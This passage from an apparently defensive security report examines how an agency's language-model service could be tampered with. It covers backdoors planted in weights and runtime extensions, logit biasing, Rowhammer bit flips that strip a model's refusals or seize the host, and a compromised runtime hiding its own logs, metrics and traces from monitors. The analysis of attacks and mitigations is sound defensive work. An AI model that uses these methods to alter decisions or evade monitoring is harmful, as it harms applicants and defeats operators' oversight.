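All of the agency's prompts start with the same instructions, so a replica can reuse its cached work on those instructions. The cache holds arrays of numbers, which the server looks up by the tokens that produced them.

An intruder could run the model on altered instructions of the same length and store the results in the cache under the entry for the approved ones. Every application that later reused the entry would get an answer based on the altered instructions, even though the prompt, template and weights remained correct. This is a deduction from how the cache works, not a measured result, but vLLM could make a similar error by accident if it mixed up images that share an identifier.

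The intruder needs access to the serving process, or write access to the cache if several replicas share one in separate storage. The method can't easily single out one applicant, because it affects every request with the same beginning. The altered entry disappears when the server clears the cache or restarts, so an investigator who arrives a day later may find no sign of it.

### Weights in memory

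After the inference server loads the weights, it computes answers from the copy in memory, so changing that copy alters the model without changing the weights file.

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates an attack that changes a model's weights while the program using it is running. The attacker has a copy of the model and administrator rights on the victim's machine. To prepare the change elsewhere, the attacker adds a trigger, such as four bright pixels in a corner, to copies of some training images and labels them with the desired answer, then calculates which weights most influence that answer and retrains only those. On the victim's machine, a program searches the process's memory for a short run of known weight values and overwrites the selected weights with the retrained ones.

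The method keeps the change small because sending and writing a whole new model could attract attention. The largest model tested was an image classifier with 46 million weights, which got 95.0% of ordinary images right. With up to 1,000 neighbouring weights altered in each layer, it got 93.7% right and gave the attacker's answer for 98.5% of images with the trigger. With only 1,000 weights altered in total, 0.002% of the model, it still gave the attacker's answer for about 93% of triggered images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 92%. A careful accuracy test would catch a loss of that size, but would probably miss the change to another tested model, a detector of malicious PDF files. Its accuracy on ordinary files stayed at 96.5%, while the trigger produced the attacker's result 97% of the time.

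This method searches a process's ordinary memory. The working weights of a large language model are usually in GPU memory, where the search would not find them. An intruder would need to run code inside the serving process or intercept the weights on their way to the GPU.

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Subnet Replacement*, intercepted a model's weights during loading. They also removed the need for a copy of the victim's model. Their attacker has to know only its architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, and many services use standard architectures. The attack has three steps:

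1. The attacker trains a very narrow network, one or two channels wide, to output about 0 for ordinary images and about 100 for images with the trigger.
2. The attacker writes this network over a strip of the same shape that runs through the victim's layers, and sets the connections between the strip and the rest of the model to zero.
3. The attacker connects the strip's output to the desired answer. When the trigger appears, the large number outweighs everything else the model has computed.

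Qi and colleagues tried this on ten separately trained copies of a standard image classifier, replacing less than 0.05% of each. The share of triggered images that produced the attacker's answer rose from 0.77% to 96.01% on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.31%. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a fuller paper from later that year, reports 100% success and a 0.02% fall in accuracy on the same type of model.

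The researchers changed the weights during loading by putting a malicious library on their laboratory server and editing the environment variables so that the model's process loaded it. The library then wrote the new strip into memory along with the genuine weights. The model file did not change, so its fingerprint would still have matched the approved one. They also replaced the strip after loading, by injecting code into the running process.

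A direct patch to memory leaves no new file, but a restart removes it because the server reloads the original weights. A malicious library repeats the change at every start, but the library and the edited setting stay on the machine, where an investigator can find them. The agency can remove both kinds of change by regularly replacing its replicas with new ones from the approved image, provided that the image and the deployment settings are clean.

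These experiments used image classifiers and other small models, so their success rates don't transfer directly to the agency's language model.

### Tensors during computation

Unlike a model's weights, the tensors (arrays of numbers) that pass between its layers change with each request. Code that can read and write these tensors can check a request while the model is processing it, and interfere only if the request meets certain conditions.

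In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built AiSPY, a malicious runtime extension that changes model outputs. It registers through the same interfaces as legitimate accelerators, and an operator might install it as a package that promises faster performance. It runs with ordinary user permissions. It starts no other programs and opens no network connections, so blocking outbound traffic would not affect it.

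AiSPY runs a loop called "observe and execute". In the observe step, it checks the tensors it can reach for a condition, sometimes using a tiny neural network of its own. If the condition is present, AiSPY alters the computation in the execute step; otherwise, the model's answer passes through unchanged. At the inference stage, AiSPY alters the logits, the scores a model gives to its possible answers, by raising the score of the attacker's answer until it is the highest. The extension can also keep information from one batch of data to the next, so a version aimed at the agency could stop after 500 approvals a day.

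How much an extension can reach depends on the software that runs the model:

- **ONNX Runtime**, Microsoft's engine for models in the ONNX format, gives the widest access, but mainly during training. A registered extension can then read and change weights and the gradients that update them.
- **PyTorch** gives an extension no overall view of the tensors. Code in the process has to attach hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls at particular points in the computation.
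- **TensorRT**, NVIDIA's engine for running finished models, gives a plugin only the tensors declared as its inputs.

A TensorRT plugin has narrow access, but it can change an answer if it receives the final scores. That access may not be enough to recognise the trigger. In the researchers' TensorRT demonstration, a separate small detector examined each image before the engine ran, and the plugin then adjusted the score. If the agency's replicas ran vLLM, they would give an attacker more access, because vLLM's general plugins can patch the engine's internals.

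The inference-stage tests used image classifiers. In one, AiSPY targeted a whole group of similar images instead of using an artificial trigger. It made the classifier give the attacker's answer for 98.8% to 100% of the group, while accuracy on other images fell by less than 1%. In another, a TensorRT plugin succeeded on 94.3% of triggered images. A version for ONNX Runtime reached 100% and added about 2 to 5 milliseconds per image. That delay might be noticeable in a fast image service but would be hard to notice in a language model that takes a second to answer.

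The small network that recognised triggers was less precise. The researchers trained it on only 50 images with the trigger, and it detected 96% to 98% of triggered images but also reacted to 1.0% to 3.1% of ordinary ones. At that error rate, an extension in one of the agency's replicas would activate by accident about 500 to 1,550 times a day. About 70% of those applications should be refused, so the accidents would add at least 350 false approvals a day. An intruder who works with text can avoid this problem by matching an exact phrase.

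Defences that look for a backdoor in the model have little to find because the weights are clean. Rahaman and colleagues tried STRIP, which blends an input with other images and treats an unusually stable answer as a sign of a trigger. It caught only 18% to 27% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary ones. They also trained a detector on timing and activity figures from each layer, using 150 runs with AiSPY active and 150 without. The detector was right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

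The researchers also scanned AiSPY's files with five malware tools, none of which classified them as malicious. ClamAV, with 3.6 million signatures, and LOKI reported nothing. CAPA, Malcat and YARA found only features that harmless programs share, such as the ability to create processes or references to common file types. These results are limited evidence of stealth because none of the public rule sets had a rule for malicious runtime extensions. Rahaman and colleagues describe the result as a gap in the rules' coverage. Someone could write a rule for AiSPY now that it is public, although an attacker could then change the code to avoid it.

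Inspecting the model's computation graph, the diagram of its operations, is not a reliable check either. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave a malicious operation the same name, settings and dimensions as a standard Microsoft one, and the two looked identical in a graph viewer. The malicious operation copied the model's internal data without changing its answer, so testing the outputs would not have exposed it.

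AiSPY still has to exist somewhere as a file. The researchers think auditing plugin files, compiled engines and start-up code is a workable defence against the TensorRT version. For the agency, this means keeping a list of permitted extensions with a fingerprint of each, because vLLM's setting restricts general plugins only by name.

AiSPY's most striking results come from training, where it needed only one poisoned image to plant a backdoor that worked 92% to 98% of the time. These results do not apply to a service that only runs a finished model.

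### Token sampling and the final response

A language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the inference server uses those scores to choose the next token. If "refuse" scores 4 points higher than "approve" and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of approval is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. An intruder who adds 8 points to "approve" puts it 4 points ahead and raises its probability to 98.2%. Many inference servers accept such an adjustment as an ordinary request setting, so someone who controls the gateway could change decisions without running any code in a replica.

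A small adjustment to every application would be harder to recognise. If the server always chooses the highest-scoring token, adding 0.5 to the score for "approve" changes the outcome only for applications where "refuse" led by less than 0.5. These are the closest decisions, so a human reviewer might find each approval reasonable. The intruder could not choose who benefited, but could tune the adjustment until about 500 refusals a day became approvals.

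On servers that choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, even an unaltered model would approve some weak applications by chance, so a single odd decision would not prove tampering. The agency should have its server always choose the highest-scoring token, so that each application has one expected answer. It should also record the sampling settings at both the gateway and the replica, because a difference would show that someone had changed them on the way.

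After the server turns the tokens back into text, an intruder can replace the decision using the same wrapping technique as the RAGFlow intruders. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, works with any model and can be limited to a single applicant. The model's computation is still correct, so only comparing the delivered answer with a recomputed one would reveal the change.

An intruder with full control of the serving process can change outputs through its code and has little need to alter weights or tensors. An operator who guards only the weights would leave this easiest method open. Altering weights or tensors is useful mainly for hiding the purpose of an attack. An investigator who finds code that replaces "refused" with "approved" can read what it does, but Costales and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to work out what altered weights are for.

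### Crude and conditional tampering

Crude tampering affects requests of every kind. In one AiSPY experiment, reversing the signs of 25 carefully chosen weights cut an image classifier's accuracy from 89.0% to 0.5%. That would make a service unusable, and its operator would know within minutes. Conditional tampering changes an answer only when a request meets a condition set by the intruder.

An accuracy test averages over its own test cases, so conditional tampering can lower the result by at most the share of those cases that meet the condition. If the trigger is a phrase that the intruder invented last week, a test set from last year will not contain it, however large the set is, and the measured accuracy will not change.

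Suppose the agency tests a compromised replica with 10,000 old applications, of which the model should refuse 7,000. If the intruder turns a random 500 of the replica's 35,000 daily refusals into approvals, about 100 of the test answers will change and accuracy will fall by about one percentage point. If the intruder approves only applications with the invented phrase, none of the test answers will change.

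Testing on recent applications is only slightly better. If all 20 replicas are compromised and 500 of the service's 1,000,000 daily applications contain the phrase, a random sample of 10,000 will include about five. Accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. If the agency ran its test on the model file in a separate environment, the test would not involve the compromised runtime and would miss even crude tampering there.

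*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) gives evidence that a hidden trigger can also leave a language model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Tanveer edited about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion stored parameters so that a trigger made the model produce a chosen marker word. The work took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

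Eight prompts are far too few to show that the two models agree on everything. The same study found a much larger disturbance in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, which failed the study's test for unchanged behaviour. Tanveer edited a stored model, so a fingerprint of the approved file would expose the change. If an intruder made the same edit to a running model in memory, the stored file would still match its fingerprint.

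Conditional tampering also has drawbacks for the intruder. The agency's gateway spreads applications evenly, so a triggered application has only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a single compromised replica. To get 500 false approvals a day from that replica, the intruder would need about 10,000 triggered applications a day across the service. With a poisoned image in all 20 replicas, 500 would be enough. An intruder who controls only one replica might instead choose a condition that many genuine applications already meet, such as a particular district. A large enough test set would probably include some of those applications, and the agency could find the problem by comparing accuracy across districts.

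An invented trigger also stays in the text of the applications that used it. If the agency has kept the original requests at the gateway, it can look for a phrase shared by a few applications it has confirmed were falsely approved, then search for that phrase in all the others.

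## How memory faults change weights and GPU code

An attacker who cannot run code in the serving process may still be able to change the model by exploiting Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. When a program accesses one row of memory many times in quick succession, bits in neighbouring rows can flip. A program that shares a GPU with a replica can therefore alter data it isn't permitted to access. In 2026 researchers used such flips to take over the whole host, which would let an attacker falsify logs as well as answers.

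### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. To read anything in a row, the chip must activate the whole row, and each activation drains a little charge from the rows beside it. Charge also leaks away by itself, so the chip refreshes every row at regular intervals. In GDDR6, the type of memory on many workstation GPUs, the interval is 32 milliseconds. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a nearby cell can lose so much charge that its bit changes. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the minimum number of activations needed to change a bit ranged from 12,300 to 15,800 across four NVIDIA cards.

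A GPU normally keeps programs apart by controlling which addresses each one can use. Rowhammer bypasses this control because the attacking program reads only its own memory. No access check fails, so the system has no forbidden access to log.

Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, so the attacker has to find them and then get the victim's data stored there. Modern chips also have a defence called target row refresh, which tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overload it by accessing many decoy rows.

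### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Language models commonly store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. In the half-precision format, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

For the number 0.5, the sign and fraction bits are 0 and the stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the value to 2^15, or 32,768. That is 65,536 times the original. Flipping any other bit changes the value much less.

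| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −1 and 1, so flipping it multiplies any ordinary weight in that range by 65,536. Some models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. In bfloat16, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

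One such weight can dominate a layer's output because each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If 1,000 weights of 0.5 each receive an input of 1, the sum is 500. After the flip, one weight contributes 32,768, while the other 999 contribute 499.5 in total.

Tom's Hardware reports that GPUHammer, a 2025 attack from the University of Toronto, cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1% by flipping a single bit in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card.

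Damage of this kind is easy to notice. Suppose it left one of the agency's replicas approving a random half of its applications. The replica would approve 25,000 a day instead of 15,000, and approvals across the service would rise from 300,000 to 310,000. That increase is about 22 standard deviations, so the damage would be visible even in the overall approval rate. A restart would undo the flip, but the attacker could then hammer the memory again.

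### Removing a model's refusals

A few carefully chosen flips can change one behaviour and leave the rest of the model working. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PRISONBREAK*, targeted the training that makes a language model decline harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to make explosives. ("Refusal" here means declining to answer, and has nothing to do with the agency's refusals of payments.)

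They first tested ten open models, assuming an attacker could flip any bit. Between 5 and 25 flips were enough to make the models comply with 80–98% of harmful test requests, with little effect on their ordinary performance. The researchers then attacked five models on an A6000 GPU, using only bit flips that were possible in its memory. They had just two usable memory locations but still succeeded on 69–91% of requests.

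The attack on the real card depended on several conditions. The attacker's program and the model took turns on the same GPU, and both stayed in its memory between turns. Error correction was off. The platform moved idle programs' data out to the host's memory and back, and used a particular memory allocator. The attacker also knew the model's architecture and weights, which are public for open models. The exact weights were not always necessary, because bit flips found for one model also worked on others with the same architecture and initial training. Keeping an adapted open model private therefore gives an agency only limited protection.

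Coalson and colleagues did not test a model that makes administrative decisions, but their results suggest that an attacker could look for bit flips that make such a model decide in applicants' favor more often without damaging its other abilities. These flips would affect every application the replica processes, so the attacker could not choose who benefits. A backdoor would give the attacker that choice, and earlier studies that they cite used bit flips to plant backdoors, mostly in image classifiers.

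### From page tables to GPU code

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to give an unprivileged GPU program access to all of a GPU's memory. The GPU was an A6000 with error correction turned off.

The attack targets page tables, the lists that a GPU uses to convert each program's addresses into physical locations. A program normally cannot read or change its own page table. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as users' data, however, so Rowhammer can reach them. The attack has three stages:

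1. The attacker arranges for one of its program's page tables to occupy memory with a weak cell.
2. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows until a bit flips in the table, so that one of the program's addresses now leads to a different physical location.
3. The attacker arranges for that location to hold another of the program's page tables. The program can then edit the table as if it were ordinary data and give itself access to any part of the GPU's memory.

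With that access, an attacker could rewrite weights freely, without depending on which memory cells are weak. The researchers instead altered code in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which many models use. They disabled a single branch instruction, which tells the GPU which step to perform next, and ran five standard image classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among the 1,000 image categories. The models still returned valid category names, and running times changed by less than 7%.

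An operator who compared checksums of the weights in memory with the approved file would find no mismatch, because the weights are correct. Restoring the model file would not help, because the fault is in a library that every model on the GPU may share. The operator would also have to check the GPU's code, but Lin and colleagues point out that users normally cannot see that code.

The published change was still crude, because a replica that guesses at random would stand out in the agency's approval rate, as in the example above. The researchers did not demonstrate a code change that affects only chosen requests, but an attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory could in principle install one of the weight backdoors from the previous section.

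Using GPUBreach, the researchers also copied a language model's weights from a running inference server, and they recovered a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

### From the GPU to the host

An attacker who controls GPU memory can then attack the host, because the GPU and the host exchange data directly. The IOMMU is meant to limit which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two attacks by independent teams that took full control of the host from an NVIDIA card, but only with the IOMMU disabled, which he says is the default firmware setting. The GPUThor paper identifies the two attacks as GDDRHammer and GeForge.

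GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU enabled. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the host with high privileges, must share some memory with the GPU to receive messages. The driver used a length field in those messages without checking it. The attackers put a false length there, which made the driver write past the end of a buffer and corrupt its own data. That led to root access, meaning full administrator rights. The researchers confirmed that this last step worked on a wide range of driver versions. It also worked on two other GPU models, a laptop card and a server card, but the researchers simulated the bit flips there because they could not produce real ones.

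An attacker who starts with only shared hardware can therefore end up in control of the host, including its stored logs.

### What error correction catches and misses

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising users to turn on error correction. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. NVIDIA does not publish its method, but Lin and colleagues infer from their GPUThor tests that the A6000 keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes, which is enough space for eight 16-bit weights. The hardware calculates the check byte when it writes the data and again when it reads them, then compares the results. What happens next depends on how many bits in the 16 bytes have flipped:

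- **One flip:** the mismatch identifies the wrong bit, and the hardware corrects it.
- **Two flips:** the mismatch reveals an error but cannot locate it. The driver stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset.
- **Three flips:** the mismatch can be identical to the one that a single flip elsewhere would cause. The hardware then changes a fourth bit that was correct, records a corrected error and passes on the damaged data.

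The last case produces false telemetry even though nobody has tampered with the logging software, because the GPU adds one to its count of corrected errors when the data are wrong.

Error correction would have blocked the earlier attacks because their flips were rare and isolated. GPUHammer found about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, so two flips were very unlikely to fall within the same 16 bytes. Its method activated the target row roughly 17,000 times between refreshes, about as often as each decoy row and barely above the threshold for bit flips. GPUThor activates the target row about 110,000 times, far more often than the decoys.

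The researchers tested GPUThor on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards. They hammered four banks (separate blocks of memory) on each card for 24 hours per bank, with error correction off. The table also compares how long a full page-table attack took with the two methods.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes | Attack time, GPUHammer's method | Attack time, GPUThor |
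|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

All four cards therefore produced errors that error correction could not repair. The researchers demonstrated this directly only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn error correction on. The double and triple flips on those cards are good evidence that error correction would fail there too.

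With error correction on, the A6000 produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error across the four banks. Uncorrectable errors occurred about once an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker who kept causing them would put a cloud machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day, given typical repair times. Operators would easily notice that much downtime.

Two versions of the attack also took control of the host. The first used the silent error, which doesn't stop the GPU, and worked even with the IOMMU on. The second used double flips and needed the IOMMU to be off. After the hardware detects a double flip, GPU programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the damaged data until the driver stops them. The attack on the host took less than 1 millisecond.

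NVIDIA's 2025 advice is therefore still worth following, but no longer enough on these cards. Without error correction, the whole attack on the A6000 took about a minute. With it, the researchers needed about four days to find suitable bits without crashing the GPU, and then less than two minutes to use them. Error correction also makes it much harder to change weights directly, because an attacker would need three flips within the same group of eight weights. The single silent error may understate the risk, because the four banks tested hold only about half a gigabyte of the card's 48, and the rest of the memory probably contains more bits that can fail this way.

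Error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and can slow programs by up to 10%. If the agency's 20 replicas were running at full capacity, it might need as many as 23 to handle the same traffic. This overhead helps explain why error correction is often off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with it disabled by default.

The GPUThor team reported its findings to NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA asked the team to keep them private until 25 August, when the company planned to release a new security notice. Operators of these cards should follow NVIDIA's current notice, because the July 2025 advice predates GPUThor.

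### Data-centre GPUs with HBM

Large language models often run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, a type of memory stacked close to the processor. None of these studies flipped a bit on such a GPU, although GPUThor tested one, the A30. GPUThor also found no flips on several cards with other kinds of memory or of a newer generation, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The A30 uses an older version of HBM, and the team tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, using patterns developed for GDDR6. The cards may have better defences that a different pattern could still defeat. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's 2025 notice indicates that several generations may be affected, including Hopper, whose main data-centre models use HBM.

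Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, so a double flip need not stop other programs. GPUs with HBM3 or GDDR7 add error correction inside the memory chip. Neither feature would reliably stop a triple flip if someone found a way to produce one.

### The study behind CNN's report

On 29 October 2026, CNN reported on a different kind of attack in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The article is based on *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a study by the security company Eclypsium. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) confirms that NVIDIA was a partner in the demonstration.

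The Taipei reporter 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. 何 also reports that an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute and that users would not notice them.

The attacker in this study starts with much more access than one who uses Rowhammer. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the study as saying that a "sufficiently privileged component" can alter weights and prompts after the usual checks. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) explains that compromising any one of the many pieces of hardware that AI systems depend on could be enough.

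NVIDIA reportedly replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Both positions can be right, because the protections work only where operators have turned them on and the privileged components are sound. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells products that protect hardware and firmware, but two independent hardware experts endorsed its findings.

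### How realistic these attacks are

The Rowhammer attacks on other people's models assume that the attacker is already running a program on the victim's GPU. This can happen when a cloud provider or a Kubernetes cluster lets several customers' containers take turns on one card. Such sharing is most likely with small models, which leave room on the card for others. Dedicated GPUs would keep other customers off the cards that run the agency's replicas.

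Dedicated GPUs do not protect against an intruder who has already broken into a replica. GPUBreach and GPUThor both reached the host from an ordinary program on a machine with only one customer. An intruder in the serving process has the GPU access such an attack needs and could use it to move from the replica to the host.

To find weak memory cells, an attacker needs only time on the victim's GPU, even before it is assigned to the victim. Altering library code requires knowing which versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS the victim runs, and the attacks on the host rely on a separate leak of kernel addresses. A skilled group could meet these requirements, and the GPUBreach code is public, but most criminals would find it much easier to use a stolen password or an unpatched gateway.

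The table compares the defences available to an operator.

| Defence | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | GPUHammer, PrisonBreak and GPUBreach in their published forms | Crashes from double flips; GPUThor's attacks on the host |
| IOMMU | GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's double-flip attack on the host | GPUBreach; GPUThor's attack through a silent error |
| A GPU on which researchers found no flips | All the Rowhammer attacks described here | New hammering patterns |
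| Unified memory switched off | GPUBreach's method of placing page tables | Direct changes to weights; some programs need the feature |
| Alerts on memory-error counts | Nothing directly, but a sudden rise can reveal hammering | Silent errors that look like corrected ones |

Unified memory lets the GPU and the host share one set of addresses. Changing NVIDIA's driver could help more than switching unified memory off, because the driver could keep page tables away from users' data and check every message from the GPU. Only NVIDIA or someone who maintains a modified driver can make those changes.

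GPUThor found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising, so the agency should set its alarm on the first unusual increase. When an error can't be corrected, the GPU replaces the affected row with a spare. On the A6000, hammering used up a bank's eight spares within 18 hours. A healthy card would rarely do that, so repeated row replacements deserve investigation even if the replica's answers look normal.

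If the agency used A6000 cards, it should turn on error correction and the IOMMU, since each blocks attacks that the other doesn't. When it next buys or rents hardware, it should choose a model on which researchers have tried and failed to produce bit flips. If it rents, it should confirm that the provider lets customers enable error correction.

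## How a compromised runtime falsifies its own telemetry

An intruder who changes a model's answers usually also wants the records to look normal. In the agency's service, a replica writes most of the records about itself, so code in the serving process can change both the answers and the records. It can suppress, alter or invent records, or hide a real one among many irrelevant ones. Whether this works depends on who collects the records and whether another component has counted the same events.

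### Four operations on a log line, a metric and a trace

Suppose the compromised replica approves an application that the model refused. The table shows how each operation could help to hide the change.

| Operation | Log line | Metric | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress | The server writes no line for the application | The server leaves the application out of its totals | The server sends no span for the step that changed the answer |
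| Alter | The line contains "refused" | The server adds one to refusals instead of approvals | The span has a shorter duration, which hides the extra work |
| Invent | A line records a human review that never happened | The server publishes a pass for a self-test it did not run | A span records an eligibility check that never ran |
| Bury | Thousands of harmless warnings surround the line | Random errors in earlier totals make an odd total look ordinary | A flood of routine traces hides the one that matters |

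Suppressing all telemetry is easy to notice. A replica that handles a steady 50,000 requests a day writes a decision line about every 1.7 seconds, so a minute without one should raise an alarm. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used. Its entry *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists an abrupt end to logs after someone opens a privileged command line as a sign of tampering. It also advises operators to check regularly that every expected monitoring agent is still reporting.

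Selective suppression is harder to see. If the intruder drops only the lines for the 500 false approvals, the log still holds 49,500 lines, which looks like slightly low traffic unless someone compares it with the gateway's count of 50,000. Missing traces are even harder to notice because many services keep only a sample. If the agency keeps one trace in 100, about 495 of the 500 would be missing anyway.

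An altered record leaves no gap, so if the server counts a false approval as a refusal, its total number of decisions is still correct. An intruder can also change a metric's definition without touching any record. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, give the example of redefining "success" as the HTTP status code for a missing page. They recommend auditing changes to such rules and comparing the events a program emits with those the analytics system receives. MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) similarly suggests comparing fingerprints of data at origin and destination. Both comparisons can expose changes made in transit, but not a false record written by the serving process itself, because the two copies will match.

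A compromised replica risks detection if it invents a whole application, because the gateway has no matching request. Adding a false detail to a real application is safer. For example, the replica can record a span for an internal check that never ran, since no other component can observe whether it did.

Burying real log lines needs the least access, because anyone who can send requests can fill a log with errors. An intruder in the serving process can write so much that the real lines are overwritten. By default, Kubernetes keeps at most 50 MiB of local logs for each container, so a process that writes 10 MiB a second replaces all of them in about five seconds. Any line the forwarding agent has not read by then is lost.

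Noise can also hide a change in a metric. Suppose a drift monitor estimates normal variation from a replica's past counts, and the real standard deviation is about 102 approvals a day. If the intruder spends a month adding random errors with a standard deviation of 300 to the daily counts, the monitor's estimate rises to about 317. A later jump of 500 approvals is then 1.6 standard deviations and does not trigger an alarm.

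### Collectors, from the nearest to the farthest

An intruder can corrupt a collector's records by feeding it false data or by taking control of it. The two methods often require different levels of access.

| Collector | Enough to feed it false data | Enough to edit or disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter inside the process | Serving process | Serving process |
| Sidecar container that reads logs | Serving process | Control of the sidecar, or host |
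| Agent on the host | Serving process | Host |
| Kernel sensor | Host | Host |
| GPU counters | Host; shared hardware for some error counts | Host |
| Gateway's own measurements | Control of the gateway or its host | Control of the gateway or its host |
| Cloud provider's records | Control of the provider's systems | An account that can change logging settings |

An exporter is the code that publishes a program's metrics, log lines or spans. It runs inside the serving process, so it offers no protection against an intruder who is already there. According to MITRE, the espionage group APT5 has used this kind of access, inserting text into a running process to prevent certain log events.

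A sidecar is a helper container that runs beside the main one. If it only forwards the server's log lines, it forwards the false ones too. If the two containers share a log file, an intruder with container-level access can also edit the file before the sidecar reads it. A sidecar that works as a network proxy is more useful because it handles each answer as it leaves the replica. But the containers normally share a network address, so an intruder who can change the network rules may be able to send traffic around the proxy. The agency should therefore deny its inference container permission to change those rules.

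An intruder who controls the host can stop its log-forwarding agent, but one confined to an ordinary container cannot. TeamTNT, a criminal group that attacks cloud servers, has uninstalled several companies' monitoring agents, including Alibaba's and Tencent's. A more careful intruder would leave the agent running and remove selected log lines, and a check that the agent is still reporting would miss this.

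A kernel sensor records the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to a network address. It does not rely on the inference server's own telemetry. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Inference Server Observability in Kubernetes*, recommends using such sensors to record which model files a server loads and what its request handlers do. Hirschberg's company sells security software of this kind, but the sensor's independence is a real advantage. Zhang and colleagues list signs that it could detect, including attempts to attach to the inference process's memory and changes to the settings that control which libraries the process loads. It might also have detected the malicious library that Qi and colleagues loaded by editing environment variables. A kernel sensor misses activity that produces none of the events it watches, and code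 that swaps one decision for another in its own memory may produce none. Someone who controls the host can also stop the sensor from recording events or falsify its output.

GPU counters measure the processor's load, memory use and errors. The driver on the host reads them, so anyone who controls the host can change the reported figures. Hirschberg explains that sensors on the host can record the server's requests to the GPU, such as copying data or starting a computation, but cannot follow what happens inside the GPU. These measurements could reveal cryptocurrency mining, but probably not the 500 false approvals, because the GPU does the same work whether or not an approval is false. An attacker who doesn't control the host can still corrupt the error counts through Rowhammer's silent errors.

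The gateway receives and records the answer that the applicant will get. An intruder in a replica can send the gateway a wrong answer but cannot change the gateway's record of it. An intruder who also controls the gateway or its host can change that record, so the gateway needs its own machine and credentials.

Cloud providers record actions in a customer's account, such as starting a machine or changing a permission. These records do not normally include a model's decisions, but they may show how an intruder got in. Amazon's customers can switch them off with sufficient permissions. According to MITRE, an intruder with the same permissions can also do this, or can disable the setting that lets customers check log files for changes. Before stealing emails from Microsoft 365 customers, the Russian espionage group APT29 disabled an auditing feature on the accounts it targeted.

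None of the five levels of access includes permission to change the provider's records, but a compromised host often holds cloud credentials. An intruder who finds one with broad permissions may be able to disable the farthest collector before touching the gateway. The agency should give its replicas no permission to change logging and keep the provider's records in a separate account.

If the agency rented a managed inference service, it would have fewer collectors of its own. The provider runs the host on services such as Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. Hirschberg notes that customers of these services cannot directly observe model loading, request handling or GPU activity. They can see some network destinations but depend on the provider for the rest.

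### What 500 extra approvals do to the totals

The standard deviations of 102 and 458 in the first example come from a binomial distribution, in which each of n applications has an independent probability p of approval:

mean = np

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p))

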